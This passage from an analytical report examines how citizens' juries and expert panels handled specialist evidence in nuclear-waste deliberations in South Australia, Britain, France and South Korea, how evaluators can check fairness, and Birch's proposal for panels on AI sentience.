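About two-thirds of the jury concluded that South Australia should not take other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances, citing consent, economics, trust and safety. About a third supported further investigation, subject to conditions. In its report, the minority complained that every speaker on economics "clearly had a negative view of the industry", as Heard quotes it. Dave Sweeney of the Australian Conservation Foundation, who opposed the plan and had been a witness before the jury, welcomed the result and wrote that the plan had failed the test. Weatherill announced on 14 November that there would be a referendum, according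 to Echo Education, but the government later dropped the proposal.

Supporters blamed the verdict on the choice of witnesses. Letting the jurors vote for witnesses by name, with no places reserved for either side, probably did cause the one-sided economics panel. It also forced democracyCo to choose between leaving the panel as it was and intervening after the vote. But nobody can say how many jurors would have changed their minds after hearing a better defence of the model. A stronger case on revenue would not have answered jurors who distrusted the government to run the site or thought Aboriginal communities had not consented. The evidence on Aboriginal opinion may also have been thin, since Manning says the jury heard only one viewpoint on it.

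Distrust had set in well before the vote on witnesses. In June, before the first jury met, InDaily (2016) quoted a comment on the consultation's Facebook page accusing the government of using a small group to get the answer it wanted. newDemocracy had advised the government to ask open questions rather than sell an outcome. Carson says that much of the material the government distributed ignored this advice, and that jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the decision had already been made. Jurors this suspicious were bound to read three late additions as pressure, though a jury that trusted its organisers might have accepted them without comment.

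The invitations may have made things worse. *The Second Citizens' Jury for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission's Report* (Office of the Premier of South Australia, 2016) shows that they included the question about nuclear waste, so people who already cared about it had more reason to reply. Manning thinks that opponents were much more willing to give up three weekends than people who were undecided or mildly in favour. This is plausible, but he offers no survey of the jurors' views on arrival, and Carson thought the recruitment remarkably free of bias. If Manning is right, letting jurors choose the witnesses would have carried the recruitment bias into the evidence.

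The jury's size and its rushed schedule caused separate problems. A group of 50 can discuss a list of names and notice that nobody on it can explain the finances, but more than 300 people at the end of a long day could do little more than queue to vote with stickers. The government had allowed six months for a consultation that Carson thinks needed two years. Meeting on both days of each weekend left the jurors little time to read, and the fifth day ran late, which cut into the time for writing the report. Some jurors began to wear red dots on their name tags to signal a no, and newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from others who felt intimidated. In an article reproduced by Equality by Lot, Wendy Russell, a practitioner involved in the process, also blames the pressure to reach a consensus and a question that turned into a yes-or-no debate despite its open wording.

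The first jury is the closest available comparison. Its members also helped choose the experts they heard, and Participedia records no dispute over the choices. This suggests that the method can work in a small group that already knows enough to ask for the right people. It does not prove that juror choice is harmless, because the first jury had about 50 members, a less divisive task and a thorough introduction from the Commission.

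With hindsight, Carson would have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days each and then brought them together for two or three more. Each jury could discuss its list properly, and they would probably not all choose the same witnesses. If one jury called nobody who could defend the financial model, another might call someone who could, and its members could bring that evidence to the joint meeting. Splitting the jury would not by itself weaken an organised bloc, since 30 people out of 328 and four out of 47 are both about 9 per cent.

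## Having opposed specialists work on the same technical questions: nuclear deliberations in Britain, France and South Korea

In South Australia, a supporter of the waste proposal had no chance to answer the critic who spoke after him. Citizens who hear experts one at a time often have to guess what each would have said about the other's evidence. Organisers can reduce this guesswork by giving opposed specialists a shared task. The specialists can score the same options on the same scales, answer the same questions and then respond to each other's answers, or each write part of one book. Nuclear deliberations in Britain, France and South Korea used these methods, and one in France also shows what can happen when much of one side refuses to attend.

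### Scoring ways to deal with British waste

A plan for an underground laboratory at Sellafield failed in 1997 after a lengthy public inquiry, leaving Britain with no long-term plan for its most radioactive waste. In 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, or CoRWM, to start again and consider every option, even sending the waste into space. The committee had to find a solution that would protect people and inspire public confidence. Its members came from several disciplines and consulted citizens' panels, but CoRWM was not itself a mini-public because the members made the recommendations themselves.

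By the last stage they had 14 options left, mostly variants of storing the waste or burying it deep underground. They compared these by weighted scoring, in which specialists score every option on each criterion and somebody decides each criterion's weight. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. In this invented example, a higher score is always better.

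| Criterion | Score for burial | Score for storage | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over the next 300 years | 80 | 60 | 40% | 30% |
| Little work left for later generations | 90 | 30 | 40% | 10% |
| Freedom to change course | 20 | 90 | 20% | 60% |

With the first set of weights, burial scores 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 72, and storage scores 54. With the second set, burial scores 45 and storage 75, so the ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about the facts. Storage overtakes burial once freedom to change course gets more than about 36 per cent of the weight, if the other two criteria split the rest equally.

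A disputed score can have the same effect. Suppose a critic lowers burial's second score from 90 to 30 because they think buried waste may leak and leave later generations to clean it up. Burial then gets only 48 with the first set of weights, and storage wins. Anyone checking such an exercise therefore needs to see the scores and weights separately and know who supplied each.

In Britain, about 70 specialists on seven panels supplied the scores, according to CoRWM's final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006). They first agreed a scale for each of 27 detailed criteria and said what information they still needed. At workshops in December 2005, they typically had to defend their judgements before about ten other specialists, as well as committee members and observers. They tried to reach a consensus and put their reasons on record. CoRWM then invited comments on the scores,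 and several hundred people and organisations replied, including the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. At such workshops, a specialist may give way to a confident colleague. Formal expert elicitation guards against this by collecting judgements separately.

The committee's members set the final weights for the criteria themselves, at a public meeting, after considering views from the public and stakeholders. Four citizens' panels, 15 schools in Bedfordshire and several thousand people who met in groups with a discussion guide had said how much 11 broad criteria mattered to them. A national stakeholder forum and round tables for the nuclear sites had gone through all 27 detailed criteria.

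CoRWM's members used swing weighting, which weights each criterion by both how much it matters and how far the options differ on it. In CoRWM's example, someone buying a car may care a great deal about cost but can ignore it if all the cars cost much the same. Groups using the discussion guide ranked the environment first, yet the committee gave it only 7.1 per cent of the weight. Short-term public safety and security got 23.3 per cent each. Swing weighting may explain much of this gap, since Nuclear Engineering International reported that most options performed alike on most criteria. But a citizen who had put the environment first could not easily tell whether its low weight came from the method or from the members disagreeing about its importance.

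For the most radioactive waste, every form of deep burial scored higher than every form of storage. The committee tested this result by changing the weights and scores. Burial still came first when the committee halved the weight on burdens for future generations. For storage to come first, flexibility would have needed a weight of about 35 per cent, more than twice its actual weight. The hardest test used weights and scores that reflected environmental groups' concerns, including a lower score for burial on future burdens. Burial still came first, but local underground stores were extremely close behind. The size of burial's lead therefore depended partly on the belief, disputed by at least one committee member, that a sealed repository leaves later generations little to do.

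With tests like these, nobody needs to settle a dispute over a score that cannot change the ranking. But the tests can also make a result look more complete than it is. CoRWM's totals covered only the next 300 years, since regulators were unlikely to accept that anyone could guarantee control of a store for longer. The totals therefore left out the danger that worried many opponents most, a leak in the distant future, which the committee considered separately with panels of specialists. The members also compared the options as a whole, without scores, and most of them again preferred burial.

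In July 2006 CoRWM recommended deep burial, secure storage until a repository was ready, and a search for willing communities. Every member had endorsed the draft in April, although one recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated burial's long-term safety. All the members preferred sealing the repository early to leaving it open for several hundred years, but they could not agree whether to recommend early sealing. The citizens' panels and the schools had mostly favoured leaving it open, and some members did not want to rule that out. Sixteen years later the search for a site was still under way, with four local partnerships in place, according to CoRWM's *18th annual report, 2021 to 2022* (2023).

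Weighted scoring would probably help a panel on AI sentience compare precautions, which differ in cost, how easily a government could reverse them and how much protection they would give. It would help much less in deciding whether a system is sentient, because the specialists would first have to agree on a scale.

### The quarrel over the committee's expertise

In December 2004 a House of Lords committee criticised CoRWM for lacking scientific expertise. The government replied that the members included people with long careers in nuclear health and safety and in risk assessment. Hansard's *HL Deb 28 February 2005 vol 670 cc9-11* (2005) records Lord Jenkin asking why, in that case, ministers had suspended Keith Baverstock, the expert on nuclear health, and why David Ball, the expert on risk, had stopped cooperating in sympathy.

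The government dismissed Baverstock in April 2005, and Ball resigned. *The UK Committee on Radioactive Waste Management* (Baverstock and Ball, 2005) argued that the committee had pursued public confidence at the expense of recruiting the best scientists, and that this would itself damage that confidence. Baverstock later said that "science has been manipulated for political ends", according to The Independent. The environment department told Baty (*Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn*) that Baverstock had not contributed enough, and that the committee had dealt with public opinion first and science afterwards. The minister, David Miliband, thought the scientific basis of the committee's work had been sound.

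The two men's criticism fits the first half of the committee's work better than the second. CoRWM admits that it did not fully explain the role of science in its early stages, but both men had left before the scoring workshops. By then a panel set up by the department's chief scientific adviser was advising on who should sit on the specialist panels. Ball was not persuaded, and in August 2006, just after the final report, his *Vox pop is no substitute for scientific expertise* (Ball, 2006) called it naive to disregard expert advice in pursuit of democracy. Organisers can learn from the dispute to publish their plan for using specialists at the start, before anyone can suspect that the specialists were an afterthought.

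CoRWM also admitted a different weakness, which matters more to anyone copying the method. Few specialists from environmental groups attended the workshops, particularly the one on safety, and the committee accepted that this may have made the scores look more agreed than they otherwise would have. It attributed the low attendance to the small number of experts the groups had available. Some independent specialists who had previously worked for the groups did attend and offered criticism. This was a sensible substitute, but it left the groups free to reject the scores.

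### Answering the same questions in writing

A consensus score does not show who gave way, but a French exercise in 2019 recorded the disagreements and named who held each position. France's National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP) is an independent authority that organises public debates on large projects and plans. Before its debate on the national plan for managing radioactive waste, the organising team asked nine bodies to set out their technical disputes. They included the electricity company EDF and Andra, the state agency responsible for the waste. The critics were Global Chance and Wise-Paris, two groups of independent energy experts, and the environmental federation France Nature Environnement.

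CPDP's *Clarification des controverses techniques* (2019), the organising team's summary, describes the procedure:

1. The team drafted seven questions, and the participants approved them at a meeting.
2. Any participant could submit a technical argument on any question.
3. Another participant could reply.
4. The first could then answer the reply.
5. The team summarised the arguments on each question, marked who had made them, and put every original contribution online.

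The energy ministry's department and the nuclear safety regulator, which were jointly responsible for the plan, agreed to stay out because they were presenting their own case elsewhere.

One question was about recycling used fuel. France extracts plutonium from used fuel and makes new fuel with it, but only once. The participants accepted that this saves about 10 per cent of the natural uranium the reactors would otherwise need, or 18 to 25 per cent if the operator also reuses the uranium. They found that one could truthfully say recycling reuses up to 95 per cent of the material, or only 1 per cent. The higher figure counts everything that goes into some stage of making recycled fuel, and the lower one counts only what French reactors reuse as plutonium fuel. A citizen who heard both figures without this explanation would probably have concluded that somebody was lying.

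The experts judged recycling similarly on each criterion but disagreed about which criteria to use and how to combine them. In the terms of the British exercise, they largely agreed on the scores but disagreed on the weights, which citizens can also judge.

The organisers left ethical and political arguments out of the exercise and kept them for the public debate. This made it easier for opponents to work together but removed what many people most wanted to discuss. The organisers had drawn a group of citizens by lot to find out which questions interested the public. According to the CNDP's *Bilan de la présidente*, its chair's assessment of the debate, the group chose to ask what people had inherited and what they would leave to their children.

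The chair, Chantal Jouanno, wrote that the exercise had produced agreement for the first time on what lay behind the main disputes. She was judging her own institution's work, but anyone can check her claim against the published exchanges. Sauvons le climat, an association that supports nuclear power, made a familiar complaint about the public meetings that followed. It objected that a self-proclaimed whistleblower had been given as much time as the official safety institute at a meeting in Tours. Written exchanges largely avoid this dispute because readers can decide how long to spend on each side.

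### One source book, two opposing chapters

South Korea's 2017 deliberation was about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in's government wanted to move away from nuclear power, but work on the reactors had already begun. According to KRILA, a Korean institute that studies local government, nuclear policy causes conflict whichever course a government takes, and Moon's government turned to public deliberation as a way out of that conflict.

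The organisers invited 500 citizens, of whom 478 came to an introductory day on 16 September and 471 stayed to vote, according to Participedia. On 28 September, about two weeks before a final three-day meeting, the organisers posted them a 70-page source book. The committee running the deliberation wrote the first two chapters, which covered how the process worked and the science and history of nuclear power. The main organisations on each side wrote the other two, arguing for and against finishing the reactors.

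This was fairer to both sides than the *GM Nation?* workbook, because each side wrote its own case and could hardly complain of being misrepresented. But writing separate chapters did not require either side to answer the other. If the two gave different costs for the same electricity, a reader would need a third party, or a reply like those in the French exercise, to find out why. The committee's own chapter on the science was the one most likely to cause suspicion, since both sides had to accept wording that neither had written.

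In the final vote, 59.5 per cent favoured finishing the reactors and 40.5 per cent favoured stopping. A smaller majority, 53.2 per cent, wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. The government accepted the result and construction resumed. Because the verdict went against the government's own preference, it is hard to argue that ministers had rigged the evidence, but the source book could still have been inaccurate.

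A reporter writing in The Dissolve, who had long argued that science policy should pay attention to public opinion, felt conflicted about leaving this decision to the public and about the outcome. In *Public deliberation in Korean society*, a Korea Development Institute paper, Hwang (2022) saw a growing need for skill in planning, supporting and overseeing such deliberations.

### When one side refuses to come

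Cigéo is a planned repository for the country's most dangerous radioactive waste, about 500 metres down in a layer of clay in eastern France. A 2006 law made deep burial the preferred solution but required a public debate before Andra could apply to build the repository. Many opponents thought the debate was a sham because parliament had already chosen burial. An earlier debate had supported studying long-term storage as well as burial, and they were angry that parliament had, in their view, ignored it. Forty-four associations asked the president to postpone the new debate until France had passed a law on its energy policy, and many then announced a boycott.

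The debate opened in May 2013, and on 23 May about a hundred demonstrators stopped a meeting in the village of Bure. CNDP's *Bilan du débat public* (2014) reports that in June about 150 people in Bar-le-Duc stopped a Green politician from speaking as she explained why she opposed the repository. The commission then set up a citizens' conference and moved the debate online, where Andra faced independent experts in nine sessions.

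Seventeen citizens, nearly half of them from the two departments around the site, met over three weekends between December 2013 and February 2014. To keep Andra at a distance, the CNDP appointed a steering committee and a separate evaluation committee. According to the CNDP's *Avis du panel de citoyens* (2014), which contains the citizens' advice and the programme, the steering committee chose the speakers for the two training weekends. The citizens chose the themes and guests for the public hearing that followed, where they questioned 26 people at six round tables. They had far more preparation for this than the jurors in South Australia, who voted on their second day.

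The steering committee paired speakers on most of the disputed subjects. Fabrice Boissier of Andra and Bernard Laponche of Global Chance explained the project together. A specialist from the official safety institute described the safety risks during construction and operation, the academic critic Bertrand Thuillier responded to her, and Boissier then answered. The programme also specified what speakers had to cover. For instance, those presenting the project had to list everything that was still unfinished, which is a good requirement for any witness promoting a proposal.

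The citizens made good use of the contradictions. Andra had reported that hot water under the site flowed too weakly to compare with working geothermal plants. Geowatt, a firm working for the local information committee, had concluded that using it could be profitable. This mattered because safety rules required the developer to avoid places with exceptional resources. The citizens asked for studies independent of Andra, including a new borehole if necessary, rather than trying to decide who was right. They also noticed that some speakers confused being able to retrieve the waste with being able to reverse a decision. They declined to give an opinion on the cost because they lacked the information.

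Their advice was unanimous. They did not oppose Cigéo in principle, but they wanted full-scale tests first and saw no urgency because the waste had to cool for at least 60 years. Andra (2014) listed the advice among the documents it considered when deciding in May how to proceed. According to the Assemblée nationale, parliament passed a law in 2016 that included a pilot phase. ANCCLI (2025), the national association of local information committees, says citizens had called for one in the 2013 debate. The citizens probably had some influence, but the safety regulator had also wanted demonstrations.

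The panel still heard technical criticism despite the boycott, because Global Chance and Wise-Paris took part. Opponents could nevertheless say that the organisers had replaced them. *Commission nationale du déni du public*, published by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group that campaigns against much modern technology, accused the CNDP of getting rid of troublemakers by getting rid of public meetings. The commission had tried to hold the meetings, so the accusation is unfair about its motive, but it describes the effect fairly accurately. Jouanno later conceded that critics had been right about another fault, the lack of documents setting out opposing views in 2013.

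The opponents' reasons for staying away suggest what might have persuaded them to take part. In Korea both sides had a strong reason to participate, because the government had left a real decision to the citizens. In France the boycotters believed that the decision had already gone against them, and pairing speakers better would not have changed that. In Britain the environmental groups were mainly short of experts, and an organiser could ease that problem by paying for their time and giving them earlier notice.

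Some people will refuse whatever the organiser offers, and it would be a mistake to let them stop the process by leaving. The organiser can look for a specialist who holds the same view but does not belong to the group, as CoRWM and the CNDP both did. It can also give members the absent group's published arguments, tell them in the group's own words why it stayed away, and keep its place open until the vote. In 2019 the CNDP's report included the arguments of people who had rejected its debate, and Sauvons le climat complained that even saboteurs had earned six pages. Including such arguments risks rewarding disruption, but leaving them out would also have kept them from the report's readers.

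Andra, the agency that wants to build the repository, set up another citizens' conference in 2021 (CNDP, 2024). This arrangement was weaker because Andra was now convening the citizens who would advise on its own project. Official safety experts and local information committees have also continued a separate technical dialogue while the regulator examines Andra's application, according to CNDP's *Concertation sur le projet CIGEO* (2026).

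Even well-organised joint work may not win over people who dislike the result. *Technical issues and engagement processes* (Reedy, Anderson and Nowlin, 2023) reports an American survey which found that people's views on nuclear power may matter more than their views on the process when they decide whether to support a nuclear waste site. Most British environmental groups still opposed deep burial after more than two years of consultation, though they supported much of the rest of CoRWM's package. An organiser should therefore judge joint work by whether citizens can see what the specialists disagree about, rather than by how many opponents it converts.

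Specialists might boycott a panel on AI sentience for much the same reason as the French associations. Those who find the idea of AI sentience absurd may feel that taking part would make it look respectable, while those who think the danger is urgent may suspect that the commissioner only wants to delay. The organiser would have a better chance of getting both groups to take part by letting them help decide what the questions were before anyone had to answer them, as the nine French bodies did.

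## Checking whether the evidence was handled fairly

An evaluator can tell whether citizens had a fair chance to hear what the specialists disagreed about only if the organisers kept the right records. Record-keeping has to start before the first invitation goes out, because it is very hard to work out a year later why a witness dropped off a list. Six things are worth measuring.

| What to measure | Record to keep | What it can miss |
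|---|---|---|
| Witnesses considered | Every name, who suggested it, who said no and why | People nobody thought of |
| Speaking time | Minutes of talks and answers for each position | A strong case badly put |
| Changes to briefings | Every draft, and who asked for each change | Points absent from every draft |
| Corrections | When the error occurred and when members heard the correction | Errors nobody noticed |
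| Members' sense of balance | Short surveys each day and at the end | Views the members never heard |
| Reasons for the result | Transcripts and the final report | Reasons nobody wrote down |

An organiser could do well on several of these and still run an unfair panel, so an evaluator needs most of them.

### Invitations and refusals

Three citizens' juries met in Scottish towns in the winter of 2013–14 to discuss onshore wind farms. Researchers ran them to test the method, and Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues later interviewed all seven witnesses (*Experts and evidence in deliberation*, 2020). Roberts and Lightbody disclose in *Experts and evidence in public decision making* (2017) that they had belonged to the project team, which gave them good access but also a reason to think well of the method.

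The 47 jurors met on two Saturdays in Coldstream, Helensburgh or Aberfeldy. An oversight group, the Stewarding Board, set their task and listed possible witnesses. Each jury heard five speakers: one who gave a neutral introduction, two who supported wind farms and two who opposed them. Each speaker talked for 10 to 15 minutes and took questions for about 20. The speakers answered remaining questions by email before the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated without them. Two organisers stayed as "information officers", who could refer back to the talks or a handbook if the jurors got something wrong.

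The organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses. One of the seven sat on the Stewarding Board and stepped in because the organisers could find nobody else. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments, and half of those mentioned family or caring duties. The organisers invited several women, but none could come. An outsider who saw only the final list of seven men might have accused the organisers of bias. The refusals suggest that the problem was the terms of the invitation, because the organisers were asking people to give up Saturdays in up to three towns for expenses but no fee.

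Readers can rarely tell from published reports whether the evidence was handled fairly. Roberts, Salamon and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, reviewed the public reports of 23 British mini-publics on climate change. All of the reports gave some information about the citizens' backgrounds, but none gave any about the witnesses' backgrounds or explained in detail how the organisers had chosen the witnesses. Some organisers may have kept records that they did not publish. The review recommends demographic targets for witnesses. Such targets would have drawn attention to the seven men, but not to a demographically varied group who all held the same opinion. For a panel on AI sentience, a published count of witnesses by position would be more useful than a count by age.

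### Counting the minutes

Suppose a panel spends a day on a proposal and the evaluator times everyone who gives evidence. These numbers are invented.

| Speakers | Talks | Answers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral introduction | 15 min | 6 min | 21 min | 17% |
| In favour | 30 min | 12 min | 42 min | 33% |
| Against | 30 min | 33 min | 63 min | 50% |

The two sides had equal time for their talks, but with answers included the critics spoke for 1.5 times as long as the supporters (63 minutes to 42). If the person who gave the introduction favoured the proposal, the supporters' total rises to 63 minutes and the sides are level, so the result depends on how the evaluator classifies one speaker. In the wind farm juries, jurors and other witnesses doubted that the neutral speaker was neutral, and one witness objected that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". Two people should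 classify the speakers separately, before they see the timings, and publish any disagreement.

Equal time can still be unfair. *Deliberative Quality and Expertise* (Drury, Elstub and colleagues, 2021) reports that the wind farm organisers paired a supporter with an opponent in two of the three sessions and used a coin toss to decide who went first. Yet all the witnesses found this format a problem, mostly because the subject had more than two sides. One also thought it unfair to set volunteers against an industry that could afford slick presentations. Some positions take longer to explain than others, as the dispute over 12 minutes for South Australia's financial model showed. If members ask the critics more questions, the critics' extra time may only reflect what members wanted to know.

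The organisers should therefore write down, before anyone speaks, what share of the time they intend to give each position and why. The evaluator can then ask the organisers to explain any large difference between the planned and measured shares.

### What the witnesses noticed

Witnesses are well placed to spot each other's mistakes, but they are also rivals. In the Scottish interviews, they all considered their own evidence sound and doubted other people's. A general complaint from a witness is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. An evaluator should ask which claim was wrong and what source contradicts it.

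The organisers asked for slides in advance, but no witness sent them. Some witnesses then made unsupported claims, and three later said that the organisers should have screened the evidence. Roberts and colleagues are inconsistent about screening. They prefer publishing the evidence to vetting slides, because they think witnesses should decide what to present, but they also suggest that vetting by the oversight group might reduce the witnesses' suspicion of one another. Organisers could both check the facts beforehand and publish the recordings afterwards, but only if they enforce the deadline for slides.

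Four witnesses doubted that jurors could learn much in the time, and one felt he had to "dumb down" his material. Most said they would probably not take part again, whereas 97 per cent of the jurors were willing to. This matters for fairness because if good witnesses won't return, organisers will have fewer to choose from.

### Daily checks in the embryo editing jury

In September 2022, 21 patients and relatives affected by genetic conditions met for four days near Cambridge. They discussed whether there were "any circumstances" in which the British government should consider changing the law to allow human embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Curato, Parry and van Dijk surveyed the jurors at the end of each day and gave the organisers the results that evening (*UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*).

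The jurors could not call new witnesses, but they could send questions to absent speakers and get answers the next day. The evaluators asked the jurors whether they had received this kind of help. On the second day, four jurors had received an adequate response, 12 had not asked for anything and one was unsure. On the third day, 10.5 per cent said they had received no response. The report gives this as five people, but 19 answered, so it must be two. Other evaluators could copy the question, and adding the time of each request would show how long people waited.

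Eleven speakers gave 15 talks of seven or eight minutes, without slides. Those who came in person then moved between the tables to answer questions, which the jurors liked. Four speakers gave two talks each. Sarah Norcross, for example, explained the law and policy and later gave a talk called "Sort out the practicalities first". An evaluator measuring how much time each position received would have to classify each talk separately, because the same person can explain a subject in one talk and argue for a position in another.

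Some jurors wanted to hear from specialists in health inequality, or from religions other than Christianity and Islam. Others suspected that the question's cautious wording made a yes more likely. Their suspicion was reasonable, since it is hard to deny that a government should *consider* something in *any* circumstances. After a debriefing, the organisers replaced the planned yes-or-no vote with a scale from 0 to 10. All the jurors concluded that the government should consider debating a change in the law, but a minority thought the debate should not happen yet.

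The evaluators reported every evening, which helped to improve the process they were judging. This was probably good for the jurors, but it makes it harder to know how the jury would have gone without the evaluators. The evaluation did not cover the oversight group's discussions or the writing of the final report. Given the quarrel over the Prajateerpu report, an evaluator with enough time should cover both.

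### What satisfied members could not know

People usually enjoy being on a jury. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015), the original report on the wind farm juries, has the quotation "I've found my mojo" above its dedication to the participants. Enjoyment may make people generous when they answer survey questions about the evidence.

A survey of members can also miss a gap in the evidence. This happened at the Scottish Parliament's panel on climate change in early 2024, where 23 members, later 21, judged how well the government had involved the public in climate policy. The Parliament commissioned an evaluation from the University of Edinburgh. *2024 People's Panels Evaluation Final Report* (Vives, Goñi and Rodrigues) records that more than 70 per cent of members answered "very" or "extremely" when asked whether the experts had offered balanced and diverse views.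 But an insider told the evaluators that the chosen speakers strongly favoured the move to net zero, and that people who might lose by it were missing. A business organisation that could have spoken for them had declined, and its replacement was a "cheerleader for the Net Zero transition".

The members could not have known who had declined. It is better for a survey to ask them which view they heard least about than to ask only whether the evidence was balanced. The evaluator should also show the programme to specialists from each position and ask what is missing. If they name a gap that no member noticed, the survey results are missing something important. People who arrive with strong opinions, as many did at *GM Nation?*, can instead see bias in a balanced text.

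### Tracing reasons back to the evidence

Members can hear good evidence and then ignore it. When the climate panel drafted its recommendations, the evaluators saw members use hardly any evidence, and almost none from the first weekend. One member called the evidence part of the recommendations "really weak".

The Parliament changed its method for a second panel that autumn, on reducing harm from drugs. Its staff divided the subject into seven themes, and the members heard about all of them before picking four to study further. They used a template with questions about what was working well, what could be improved and what could be done differently. Vives and colleagues found that members now built the evidence into their recommendations as they went along. The template probably helped, but the second panel also had one question to answer instead of two, and many of its members had seen the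 effects of drugs first-hand.

An evaluator can make this check more exact by searching the transcripts for each reason in the final report. The reason may match something a witness said, contradict all the evidence or have no source. A missing source is not always a fault, because members are entitled to use their own experience. A reason that relies on a claim the organisers had already corrected is more worrying.

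Even a perfect match doesn't show that members weighed the claim. Drury and colleagues read the transcripts of the wind farm juries' second day and found that on health and the environment, jurors tended to defer to the experts or wish for clear facts that would settle the matter. When a group in Aberfeldy could not decide whether wind farms made people ill, somebody suggested "not proven", a verdict in Scottish criminal courts. On economics, jurors more often compared the experts' claims with what they knew about their own area. They were also more critical about technology, and one pointed out how much computers had changed in 25 years.

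This is one research team's reading of the transcripts, and it does not include a count of how often each kind of argument occurred. If this reading is right, jurors examine evidence best when they have some relevant experience. Members of a panel on AI sentience may well have used chatbots, but that experience could mislead them, because a chatbot might talk convincingly about feelings it does not have.

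### When the organisers set the limits

An evaluator who checks only the witnesses may overlook the question put to the panel. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", the shared online spaces also known as the metaverse. The question presupposed that these worlds should be developed. Petit and Oleart observed this panel and a 60-member Belgian panel on AI in 2024. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that both panels used citizens to lend support to policies that suited large technology companies.

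Some of what they saw is hard to defend. At the virtual worlds panel, the organisers showed a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without presenting a critical view alongside it. Members sent questions to a committee of experts, and the experts' answers were presented at the end of the first weekend, mixed with comic answers from an improvised theatre group. On the third weekend, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

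The Belgian organisers provided no introductory briefing on AI, but they handed out a list of books and films that included a book by Microsoft's president. A moderator cut off a member who remarked that the discussion of defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Gaza. The organisers were concerned that members had become too critical of AI, so they changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. In South Australia, democracyCo could at least justify adding witnesses by saying that they covered missing subjects. Choosing speakers to change members' opinions is much worse, and an evaluator could detect it if the organisers had to record a reason for every late change.

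Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they argue that the expert input clearly influenced the results. More than a quarter of the virtual worlds panel's 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market, and only one mentioned binding legislation. But the citizens might have wanted investment anyway. In Belgium, the two observers attended the plenary sessions but could follow only the French-speaking groups.

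A panel asked how companies should develop sentient AI responsibly would have the same problem, because the question doesn't let members answer that nobody should develop it. Evaluators should compare the question with its earlier drafts and check which answers each version allowed.

### An experiment that would show more

None of these evaluations assigned groups at random to hear different evidence. The wind farm project came closest to a controlled comparison because its three juries followed the same plan, but the researchers held them in different towns and tried to keep the witnesses the same. Studies such as *The importance of context and the effect of information and deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) examine opinion change, which does not show whether the members heard a fair programme.

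A better test would leave out a position on purpose. Organisers could recruit 240 people, divide them at random into 20 groups of 12, and show them filmed talks so that the delivery doesn't vary between groups. Ten groups would hear four positions on a disputed question, and the other ten would hear three, with extra time for each. Everyone would then rate the balance of the evidence, say whether a view was missing, and vote.

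If both sets of groups gave equally high ratings, satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to detect a missing witness. If their votes nevertheless differed, the omission would have changed the result without members noticing. The organisers would tell everyone beforehand that groups might hear different witnesses. Afterwards they would show the omitted talk to the groups that had not seen it and let them vote again.

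The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because members of a group influence one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. If *r* is 0.1, the divisor for groups of 12 is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so 240 people provide about as much information as 114 independent ones. Splitting the same 240 people into 40 groups of six would raise that to 160. With only one group on each side, as in a comparison of the two Scottish panels, nobody could separate the effect of the evidence from the peculiarities of the groups.

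Twenty full-length juries would cost nearly £1.7 million at the Institute for Government's average of £84,000 each. One-day online groups would cost far less, and organisers could use a second set to test the wording of the question, asking half the groups *whether* to develop a technology and the other half *how*. But people watching films for a day cannot cross-examine a witness or return a fortnight later with a better question, so members of a longer assembly might still notice a gap that the online groups miss.

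## Establishing what experts agree and disagree about on AI sentience

Before an evaluator could judge whether a panel on AI sentience had heard a fair range of evidence, specialists on all sides would have to agree on a description of that range. Birch has proposed a way to produce such a description and to divide the work that follows between experts and citizens. His critics think the proposal lets experts make a moral decision that belongs to the public.

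### What experts would decide, and what citizens would decide

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests that policymakers ask whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy, and must be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and to design and assess precautions. The evidence about an investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make the system a candidate, and people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

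The condition about precautions could matter a great deal for AI. Anyone who thinks a crab might be sentient can see why boiling it alive is a problem. But specialists might think a chatbot could have feelings and still have no idea whether an insult, a long task or a shutdown would feel bad to it. They would then have to class it as an investigation priority, for which Birch recommends urgent research rather than a debate about precautions.

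Birch has a panel of experts judge whether an AI system is a sentience candidate. If they find that it is, a citizens' panel of about 150 people decides which precautions are proportionate. The members hear evidence together, split into groups of 10 to 25 to discuss it, and apply four tests.

| Test of a precaution | What experts explain | What the citizens judge |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible in principle | Which rights it would restrict, and whether the law allows that | Whether it departs too far from shared values |
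| Adequate | How far it would reduce the risk, and how confident they are | How much risk is acceptable |
| Reasonably necessary | The harms and costs of each adequate option | Whether the people who bear the costs could accept the reasons |
| Consistent | How society treats similar risks, and what new risks the precaution would create | Whether to change the precaution or break with past practice |

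Before the panel met, the organisers would publish the list of options, and outside groups could make them add any feasible option missing from it. This would deal with Birch's own complaint about Climate Assembly UK. Members could also vote to bring in people to speak for the possible interests of AI systems. Elected politicians would keep the power to make law.

Ordinary people know a lot about suffering and about which risks they are willing to live with, and Birch designed the four tests to use that knowledge. He does not ask citizens to settle the science, because they lack the training to choose between theories. He doubts that specialists will settle it either, because he thinks the problems with their methods are too fundamental.

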